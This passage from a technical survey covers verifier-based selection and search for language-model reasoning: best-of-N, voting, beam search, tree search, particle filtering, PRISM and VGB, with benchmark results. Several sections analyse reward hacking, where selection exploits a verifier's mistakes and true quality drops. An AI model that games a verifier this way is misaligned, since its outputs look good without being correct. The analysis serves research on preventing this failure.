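P(both accept) = p t₁t₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂

The method estimates p from a few labelled questions and measures how often both verifiers in a pair accept, which gives one equation per pair. Each verifier's own acceptance rate gives another equation. For the first verifier, that rate equals p t₁ + (1 − p) f₁. Three verifiers therefore give six equations, three from pairs and three from individual verifiers, for six unknown rates.

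Weaver can then combine the verdicts using the rules of probability. If a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts an answer, this multiplies by nine the odds that the answer is right. Acceptance by a verifier with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.2. This calculation fails when verifiers share mistakes. If two verifiers like the first always give the same verdict, the formula multiplies the odds by 81 when both accept, although the second verdict adds no information. Shared mistakes can also make verifiers look more accurate than they are, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Iyengar found shared mistakes in Weaver's data.

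Weaver still performs well on average, reaching 87.7% across mathematics and reasoning tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's o3-mini, but they give that model's average as 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another, so it is unclear which did better. They also trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

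In Iyengar's tests, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score worked better than accept-or-reject selection on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for accept-or-reject selection with a single judge call.

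### Why the highest score can mislead

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to rare mistakes by the verifier. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, an attempt may get the top score because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and more attempts give the verifier more chances to overrate one. Pushing scores up until real quality falls is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

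Suppose 20% of attempts are right and score 0.9, while 79% are wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are wrong but score 0.99 because they have a feature that misleads the verifier. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains at least one right attempt and no misleading ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. The table compares best-of-N with a random choice among attempts that score above 0.5.

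| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 20% | 57% | 83% | 53% | 8% |
| Random choice above 0.5 | 20% | 58% | 93% | 95% | 95% |

The verifier is good by most measures, since it accepts every correct attempt and only 1.25% of wrong ones at that threshold. But best-of-N fails when there are many attempts, because it submits a misleading attempt whenever there is one. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of attempts grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the precision among the very highest scores, while that of accept-or-reject selection approaches the average precision above the threshold.

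Best-of-N is the better choice if a verifier's highest scores are its most reliable. On SWE-Bench Verified, it beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried, for pools of 2 to 16 attempts. Accuracy also kept rising with pool size for Lightman and colleagues' PRM, but it fell for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier when pools became very large.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, the average true quality of best-of-N has at most one turning point as N increases. Quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it does not show that quality must eventually fall. If quality does peak, a developer has only one peak to find. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for that peak but needs examples with both verifier scores and true-quality labels.

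They also study a softer version of best-of-N, which chooses attempt i with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is its score. At λ = 0 every attempt is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the example above, a pool of 64 attempts might contain 13 right ones, 50 ordinary wrong ones and one misleading one. Best-of-N would submit the misleading attempt. Soft selection with λ = 10 would submit a right one 83% of the time, because the 13 right attempts together outweigh the misleading one. With λ = 1, the many low-scoring attempts would reduce this to 31%.

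Choosing both N and λ can be difficult, so Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of attempts at random from a Poisson distribution and submits the highest-scoring attempt. Only the average number of attempts needs tuning. In their analysis, the method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between raising the score and staying near the generator's usual output. It can still over-optimise the score if the average is too high.

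Tests on robot-control models suggest soft selection helps only a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates and two kinds of error in the assumed dynamics. With one kind of error, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, and safety violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the other, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. No single setting was best for both measures under every type of error.

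Another remedy is to trust a high score less when the attempt is unlike those the verifier scores reliably. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts this idea from reinforcement learning, where it is known as pessimism. A system that is too cautious, however, may reject a better answer for being slightly unusual.

### Verifiers that compare candidates

The verifiers discussed so far in this section score each attempt separately, ignoring information in the other attempts. Voting uses some of this information by counting matching answers, but it applies the same rule whatever the attempts contain. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) train a small verifier to judge the attempts together.

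The verifier takes as input the generator's internal representations of all the final answers and the share of attempts that agree with each one. It compares each answer with the whole pool and, separately, with the answers that match it, then estimates the probability that each answer is right. The system submits the answer with the highest estimate. With training, the verifier can learn when agreement is good evidence that an answer is right.

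A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model made 64 attempts at each problem from AMC12, a school mathematics competition. The joint verifier chose the right answer from these attempts on 58.7% of problems, while the best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter PRM, reached 55.2%. A version of the joint verifier that was given only one attempt at a time predicted correctness no better than a simpler single-attempt verifier, so the gain came from comparing attempts.

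Weighted voting lowered the PRM's accuracy on every dataset. For one olympiad problem, only 1 of 16 attempts was correct. A single-attempt verifier gave that attempt the highest score, but weighted voting ranked its answer below wrong answers that appeared more often.

The joint verifier was also less affected by mistakes in matching answers, such as treating equal expressions as different or different ones as equal. When Kim, Jang and colleagues replaced the matching program with random decisions, weighted voting's accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. The joint verifier's accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.6% after they retrained it with the random decisions.

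GenSelect also compares candidates, by prompting a language model to read several solutions and choose the best. It took about 130 seconds to judge 16 solutions, while the joint verifier took 0.006 seconds. But the joint verifier needs access to the generator's internal representations, which providers of closed models usually do not offer. The joint verifier's advantage became clear only with about 16 or more attempts, and all the experiments were in mathematics.

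## Searching over partial solutions

Best-of-N and voting choose among attempts only after all of them are complete, so an attempt that goes wrong in its first line can use as much computation as a good one. *Guided search* scores unfinished solutions and uses the remaining computation to continue the most promising ones.

The possible solutions to a problem form a tree. The problem is the root, each branch is a possible next step, and a path from the root to a tip is a complete solution. With four options at each of ten steps, a tree has about a million complete paths, so a system can try only a few of them. Search procedures differ in which branches they extend and when they stop extending one.

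### Beam search

*Beam search* extends several partial solutions in parallel, one step at a time:

1. Generate K candidates for the first step.
2. Score each candidate with the verifier.
3. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Generate K/b next steps from each survivor, which gives K candidates again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, then choose among them by score or weighted voting.

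For ten-step solutions and K = 4, this takes 40 generated steps, the same as four independent attempts. The user waits longer, though, because each round can't start until the previous one has been scored.

One example is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the game with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The table follows a search with K = 4 and b = 2. The scores are invented.

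| Round | Steps so far | Numbers left | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 0.8 | keep |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 0.6 | keep |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.4 | drop |
| 1 | 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | 0.2 | drop |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | 0.9 | keep |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | 0.1 | drop |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 0.9 | keep |
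| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6, 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | 0.2 | drop |

In the third round, the system multiplies 4 by 6 and gets 24. Dropping 4 + 9 = 13 was the right choice, because no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. But the equation is correct, so a verifier that judged only correctness would not have rejected it, which is why beam search needs scores that estimate value.

Both partial solutions kept after the second round have the same numbers left, so half of the beam is redundant. A program can merge such duplicates in this game, but equivalent partial solutions are harder to recognize in ordinary prose.

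### Lookahead

The consequences of a step may become visible only later. *Lookahead* changes how beam search scores a candidate:

1. Let the generator continue from the candidate for k more steps.
2. Score the solution at the end of this continuation.
3. Use that score for the original candidate.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counts k-step lookahead search as using k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary beam search. With k = 3, a fixed compute budget therefore covers only a quarter as many candidates.

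### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. *Monte Carlo tree search* keeps the whole tree and decides again on every pass where to continue:

1. Select: start at the root and follow the most promising branches to a step that has no continuations yet.
2. Expand: generate several candidate next steps there.
3. Roll out: continue from one of them to a final answer.
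4. Pass the result back: score the answer and add the score to the total of every step on the path.

The selection rule has to balance branches that have done well against branches it has hardly tried. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, use a standard formula, choosing the step s with the highest

UCT(s) = q(s)/N(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s))

Here q(s) is the total score passed back to the step, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the search has visited a parent step ten times.

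| Branch | Visits | Right | Wrong | Average score | UCT, c = 1 | UCT, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.21 | 2.09 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.52 | 2.03 |

With c = 1 the search returns to A, which has the best record. With c = 2 it tries B instead. C also ranks above A, even though it failed on its only visit.

### Particle filtering

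Beam search always drops the lowest-scoring candidates, even if the verifier has misjudged them. *Particle filtering* gives them a chance to survive. It maintains a population of N partial solutions, called particles:

1. Extend every particle by one step.
2. Score each particle and turn its score s into a weight, s^(1/T).
3. Draw N particles at random from the population, with probabilities proportional to the weights and repeats allowed.
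4. Repeat until the solutions are complete.

A lower T favours high scores more strongly. With T = 1 and the four first-round scores from the Game of 24, the candidates would average 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 copies. If the draws are independent, the third candidate has a 59% chance of surviving, but the best candidate has a 13% chance of disappearing.

Repeated drawing can fill the population with copies of one solution. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how evenly the weights are spread. It equals N if all weights are the same and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. For the four candidates it is 3.3. Some systems redraw only when it falls below a threshold such as N/2, so they would not redraw here.

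### What the verifier has to get right

| Procedure | What the verifier scores | What the search relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Unfinished solutions, from the first step | The ranking of the candidates |
| Lookahead | Solutions a few steps further on | The ranking at that later point |
| Tree search with full rollouts | Finished solutions | Whether the final answers are right |
| Particle filtering | Unfinished solutions, from the first step | The ratios between scores |

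Beam search depends most on accurate early scores. If the verifier scores an unusual opening too low, beam search can lose every good branch in the first round. But it uses only the ranking, so squaring every score wouldn't change which branches it keeps. In particle filtering, squaring the scores would raise the best candidate's share of the draws in the example from 40% to 53%.

Tree search can work without judging unfinished solutions. An earlier system, rStar, gives them a reward of zero because small language models judge them poorly, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026). A second model reads part of each finished solution and completes the rest, and the reward depends on whether the two models agree. In the first two rounds of training rStar-Math, Guan and colleagues also scored only finished solutions, but checked them against known answers. A step's score then becomes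 informative only after several rollouts have passed through it, so not judging steps early requires extra generation. On new questions, a verifier still has to judge the finished solutions.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues tested search on 100 of the harder Game of 24 problems in May 2023. They prompted GPT-4 to propose next equations and to rate each resulting set of numbers three times, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system kept the five best candidates after each step.

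| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with written steps | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 attempts | 9% |
| At least one of 100 attempts correct | 49% |
| Search keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Search keeping five candidates | 74% |

The third row shows coverage, so even a perfect verifier choosing among 100 complete attempts would have scored well below the search. About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after their first equation, and the search could abandon such first steps immediately.

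Yao and colleagues compared the methods by the number of tree nodes visited, not by compute, and counted a whole independent attempt as one node. The ratings add considerably to the compute the search uses. If GPT-4 proposed eight equations from each of five retained partial solutions, a single round would need 120 ratings. The game also suits search unusually well because the remaining numbers contain all the information the verifier needs, and it can often rule out a bad set with a little arithmetic.

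### Results by problem difficulty

Snell and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of beam search and weighted voting over independent solutions, using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems. Both methods used the same step verifier and the same number of generated solutions, up to 256. They trained the verifier on rollouts from their own generator. A verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels had been easy to exploit, which they attribute to the different style of the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset.

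Beam search was clearly better than independent sampling with small budgets, but its advantage shrank with large ones, and it often did worse. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them on its own, and found opposite trends on easy and hard problems that the overall figures don't show.

| Difficulty | Result as the budget grew |
|---|---|
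| Groups 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse, independent sampling did not |
| Groups 3 and 4 | Beam search stayed ahead of independent sampling |
| Group 5 (hardest) | No method made much progress |

On easy problems, independent attempts already contain many right answers, and further optimisation mostly exploits the verifier's mistakes. Some searches produced repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds a right answer without guidance, so steering it can help more. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues consider lookahead representative of tree search with a fixed verifier, but their version leaves out random exploration.

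Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty performed nearly as well as independent sampling while using a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions per problem. A real system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation.

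They also trained a generator to revise its previous answers. Successive revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. The revisions needed a selector too, because the generator turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Later comparisons also suggest that no procedure is best everywhere. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best choice depends heavily on the generator, the step verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies across eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was consistently best.

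### rStar-Math

Guan and colleagues at Microsoft combined tree search with a step verifier and code execution. The generator writes each step with Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. A wrong step can still have code that runs, so the verifier scores the remaining steps.

The generator and verifier improved together over four rounds of training on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, tree search produced solutions, and the researchers trained the next generator on the best ones. They considered the search's step scores too noisy to use as exact targets, so they trained the verifier to rank the two highest-scoring candidates for the same next step above the two lowest-scoring ones.

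The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the best-of-N and search rows except the last use 8 solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME.

| Method | MATH (500) | AIME 2024 (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 58.8% | 0% |
| Trained generator, one attempt | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Trained generator, best-of-N with an outcome verifier | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained generator, tree search with the step verifier | 89.4% | 50.0% |
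| The same search with 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

Training the generator accounts for almost 20 points of the paper's headline gain on MATH, from 58.8% to 90.0%, and search accounts for almost 12. On AIME, search raises the number of problems solved by seven with 16 solutions and by eight with 64.

The search row uses a different verifier from the best-of-N row, and the table doesn't include best-of-N selection with the step verifier, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from searching. The methods also match only in the number of finished solutions. Each one takes more compute with tree search than as an independent attempt, because tree search generates and scores several candidates for every step.

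Another experiment shows the verifier's effect more clearly. Guan and colleagues kept the first-round generator, which solved 69.6% of MATH problems and 3.3% of AIME problems in one attempt, and changed only the step verifier that guided it. Search raised these scores to 75.2% and 10.0% with the first-round verifier, and to 87.0% and 43.3% with the fourth-round verifier. Replacing the generator with its fourth-round version added only another 2.4 points on MATH and 6.7 on AIME. The first verifier was weak because its training scores came from too few rollouts, so the benefit of search depended largely on the quality of the verifier's training scores.

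Training has since produced better results than this search did. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter successor that learned to reason with code tools through reinforcement learning. The model solved 80.6% of the AIME 2024 problems on single attempts, although it is twice the size of the generator in rStar-Math. Developers considering search should therefore compare it with current reasoning models.

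### PRISM

PRISM, a method from March 2026, applies the idea of particle filtering to a reasoning model, but its particles are complete solutions. It starts with ten solutions to a problem and improves them over five rounds. In each round, a verifier judges the final answer and marks every step +1 if it is correct and advances the solution, 0 if it is correct but doesn't, and −1 if it is wrong or unverifiable. The generator, verifier and reviser are all the same model, gpt-oss-20b, with different prompts.

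Suppose a solution has eight steps marked +1, one marked 0 and one marked −1. Counting the neutral step as half gives a step score of 0.85. If the verifier accepts the final answer, the overall score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.93. If it rejects the answer, the score is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26. A solution with an accepted answer always scores higher than one with a rejected answer, whatever their step scores, because the first scores at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.3.

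PRISM redraws the population when the effective sample size falls below half the population size, and it limits copies of any one solution to 30% of the population. Without that limit, a single solution would have taken over the whole population in 13% to 32% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The model then revises each solution. It usually repairs the steps marked −1, but one time in ten it tries a different approach. PRISM always accepts a revision that raises the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. For example, it would accept a drop from 0.93 to 0.26 about 20% of the time.

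The table shows averages over three runs. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and the GPQA column covers 120 science questions. The costs are estimated from the number of tokens used across all three benchmarks.

| Method with gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
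| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Repeatedly merging solutions, then majority vote | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM with weighted vote | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

PRISM did much better than voting, but used almost eight times as much compute. Its closest competitor repeatedly merges groups of solutions into new ones without scoring any steps. Both methods started from the same ten solutions and ran for five rounds, but PRISM used two-thirds more compute. PRISM's lead on AIME amounts to two more correct answers out of 90, and it did worse than the competitor on HMMT.

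Using the verifier's scores only to weight the vote made little difference. The scores were more useful during revision, where they showed the model what to repair and helped the system reject harmful changes. Pairing a small Qwen generator with larger, stronger verifiers from the same family improved the results further.

### Parallel thinking in commercial products

Companies now sell modes that work on several solutions at once. One is Deep Think, which Google introduced in its Gemini app in 2025 and which combines the candidate solutions before it answers. An advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google described a Gemini 3 version of Deep Think in 2026.

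A system could fit that description by taking a vote, by having a model read all the drafts and write a final one, or by using a step verifier to drop weak branches early. High scores don't show which method a system uses. Even without a verifier, majority voting raised accuracy on AIME from 58.9% to 76.7% in the PRISM experiments. The verifier in Aletheia is part of a loop built around Deep Think, so it doesn't show how Deep Think chooses among its own candidates. An auditor of a product with a parallel mode would have to ask the company what judges the candidates, and whether it judges steps or only finished answers.

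## When guided search does worse than independent attempts

Beam search ranks its candidates after every step and never brings back a discarded one, so one bad ranking can remove every partial solution that would have led to the right answer. Best-of-N ranks its candidates only once, after they are all complete, so a bad ranking can affect only the final choice.

Suppose at least one good branch survives each selection with probability 0.95. After twelve selections, the search still has a good branch with probability 0.95^12, or 54%. In the other 46% of cases, extra computation on the surviving branches doesn't help. Independent attempts don't have this limit, because nothing removes a good one before it is complete. If a generator is right 5% of the time, 16 independent attempts have a more than 54% chance of including at least one correct answer.

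### How dead ends get the highest scores

Joo and Klabjan (2026) model this failure mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and they treat a verifier's score as the true value plus a bias and a random error. A search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate fails when one dead end has a large enough positive error to outscore every viable candidate.

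The number of dead ends matters as much as the verifier's quality. Suppose the random errors in the verifier's scores are independent and normally distributed, and viable candidates score, on average, two standard deviations of that error above dead ends. The verifier then ranks a viable candidate above a dead end 92% of the time. The table shows how often the search loses its only viable candidate in one selection.

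| Dead ends competing with one viable candidate | Search keeps one | Search keeps four |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 3% |
| 31 | 52% | 22% |

Keeping four candidates helps because the viable one is then dropped only if at least four dead ends outscore it. But the risk of dropping it still accumulates with depth. If there are 31 dead ends and one viable candidate at each of three selections in a row, a viable candidate survives all three only 47% of the time.

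Sampling more candidates per step makes a viable one more likely to appear, but it also adds dead ends that can outscore it. This tradeoff is worst with a weak generator, because most of its candidates are dead ends.

Real errors are also not independent. A verifier that overrates one partial solution probably overrates similar ones too, so near-copies of one dead end can fill all four places. Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to select a set of candidates that maximises

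J = Σ s_i − B √(Σ k_ij)

Here s_i is the score of candidate i, k_ij is the similarity of candidates i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and B reflects how far the verifier may be wrong. The second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Suppose two near-identical candidates score 0.9 each, an unrelated one scores 0.7, and B is 0.5. The near-copies together get 1.8 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.80. One near-copy and the unrelated candidate together get 1.6 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the search keeps that pair. Joo and Klabjan report that this rule improves PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average without any retraining, and that it beats the other methods they tried in 14 of 16 settings.

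### An early lead that disappears

In experiments, guided search often starts ahead of independent sampling and then falls behind. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested beam search on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The verifier was either a value model, trained on final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success, or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. At each step, the generator proposed eight candidates for each partial solution the search had kept.

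On GSM8K, PRM-guided search scored more than 20 percentage points higher than independent sampling with one finished solution. With 16 solutions, search was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, independent sampling caught up with search guided by the value model at only four solutions. With 32, search trailed by about 20 points when guided by the value model and by nearly 30 when guided by the PRM.

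These comparisons give search an advantage because they match the methods by number of finished solutions, not by computation. Beam search generated about eight candidate steps for each step it kept, so it used several times as much computation as independent attempts and still did worse.

The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage with guided search minus its coverage with independent sampling, in percentage points, by problem difficulty. For the last two rows, the training data excluded problems of the level tested.

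| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
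| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions generally grow with difficulty, and they are larger when the verifier has not trained on problems of that level. This is a problem for guided search, whose main purpose is to find rare solutions to hard problems. It also seems to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search helped most on problems of medium and high difficulty. However, Snell and colleagues compared the answers that a system would submit, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage.

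Coverage is the relevant measure when a proof checker or a reliable test suite can pick out the right solution. On other tasks, guided search could lower a system's coverage and still increase the number of right answers it submits.

### Where the good branches go

A search can fail because the generator never proposes a viable step or because the verifier discards the viable ones. To distinguish these causes, Yu and colleagues examined unsolved problems from searches that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. They completed every candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it viable if any completion reached the right answer.

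Selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems. This analysis covered only the value model. The labels used in the analysis, like other rollout labels, can wrongly mark a viable candidate as a dead end when its value is low.

When Yu and colleagues generated more candidates per step but still kept eight, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. They also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. Larger pools contained a viable candidate for more problems, but the verifier kept one for only slightly more problems, or even fewer. It failed most often when viable candidates made up a small share of the pool, which is consistent with the calculation with 31 dead ends.

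Yu and colleagues found that search kept a viable candidate more often when it chose almost at random than when it strictly followed the verifier's ranking. They drew candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where a higher temperature T weakens the influence of the score. At T = 10, the gain over strict ranking was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both unfamiliar sets. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is then at most about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst, so the verifier has almost no influence.

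Another fix was to complete each candidate once and score the finished solution with the same verifier. Using only that score raised the rate by 1.7 to 6.0 points, while combining it with the partial solution's score helped less. Both results are for single selections, and Yu and colleagues did not report how much the fixes improved whole searches.

### The same comparison for submitted answers

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the accuracy of submitted answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to the AIME. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was the Qwen team's PRM of the same size. The table gives average accuracy and total tokens generated.

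| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Search keeping one of 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 |
| Search keeping one of 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search keeping four | 71.8% to 71.9% | 202 to 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% | 82 |

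Beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as many, but neither differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy. One set, MMLU-STEM, lowered the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% there while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Leaving out a set after seeing the results is not a fair test, but the calculation shows that tree search was not worse in general.

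Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. It reached a final answer on only about half of the problems, probably because early steps often scored higher than later ones, so it kept returning to the top of the tree.

Cinquin and colleagues also tried to make the search better at finding high scores, using a method that keeps sampling candidates for the next step until the expected gain in score no longer justifies another sample. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on the penalty they set for each sample. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help either. At least one of eight independent solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the generator could often solve problems that these searches did not. The searches fell short because partial solutions with higher scores were not reliably better.

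The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on most of the other problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems. Part of the drop at earlier steps would occur even with a perfect verifier, because more of the outcome is still undecided at that point. But whatever the cause, the search has to use these weaker scores to make its early selections. Monte Carlo tree search partly avoided the problem because this version used only the scores of finished solutions.

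The study also tested the rules for turning step scores into one score.

| Rule for best-of-8 | Accuracy | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 72.7% | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.58 |
| Average | 72.1% | 0.55 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.53 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 0.21 |
| Sum | 67.6% | 0.02 |

The results for the first four rules are too close to rank them. The maximum and the sum did significantly worse, falling below majority voting. The maximum depends only on the best step, and the sum grows with each extra step, so it favours long solutions.

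### Small errors that grow with length

Even small verifier errors can distort a search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when every estimate of value is nearly right. The goal is to sample acceptable answers in the same proportions as the generator would, so that guidance removes bad answers without reducing variety. With exact values, a system can do this one step at a time. It multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next step by the value after that step, then draws a step in proportion to the results.

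In their example, a generator writes strings of H letters, with a, b and c equally likely at every position. A string is acceptable if it contains no c. A partial string of h letters with no c has value (2/3)^(H−h), the chance that none of the remaining letters is a c. With exact values, the system never draws c and chooses a and b equally often, as it should.

Now suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. At each position, a has weight 1.1 and b has weight 1, so the system draws a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. Over 100 letters, the average string has 2.4 too many a's, which is half a standard deviation and hard to notice. Over 1,600 letters, it has 38 too many, almost two standard deviations. The probabilities of single strings can change much more. At 100 letters, the string of all a's is 105 times as likely as it should be, and the string of all b's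 is 1/131 as likely, even though no estimate is off by more than 10%.

Every string in this example is still acceptable, but the strings are less varied. In a reasoning system, the overrated letter could correspond to a style of argument that the verifier scores slightly too high. After many steps, nearly all partial solutions would use that style, and the search would rarely find an answer that needs a different approach.

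Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even with exact values. Suppose the first of eight binary digits decides between two branches. In one, every answer earns a reward of 1/8. In the other, one answer in 16 earns 1 and the rest earn nothing, for an average of 1/16. If beam search keeps at most eight candidates at a time, it eventually drops the branch with the lower average, so it always ends with a reward of 1/8. Sampling in proportion to reward finds an answer worth 1 a third of the time. Beam search fails this way only when rewards are graded. If answers are either right or wrong and values are exact, the highest-valued candidate can lead to a right answer whenever any candidate can.

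### Letting the search step back

To stop errors from accumulating, Rohatgi and colleagues let the system erase its last step. Their method, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial answers:

1. Give the move back to the previous partial answer a weight equal to the estimated value of the current one.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the estimated value after it.
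3. With probability 1/2, stay where you are. Otherwise choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat for a set number of moves, and start again if the walk does not end at a finished answer.

In the three-letter example with exact values, the weight for going back equals the combined weight for adding a or b, so the walk goes back as often as forward. If the verifier overrates partial strings ending in a by 10%, the walk is more likely to enter them, but the same overestimate also raises the weight for going back from them. The walk goes back in 51% of its moves from a string ending in a, compared with 49% from a string ending in b.

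These effects cancel exactly in the long run. For any two neighbouring partial answers, the same estimate determines how often the walk moves in each direction. A finished answer has only one neighbour, so the share of time the walk spends there depends only on the generator's probability for it and on the final check. Errors at intermediate steps affect how long the walk takes, but not which finished answers it spends the most time at.

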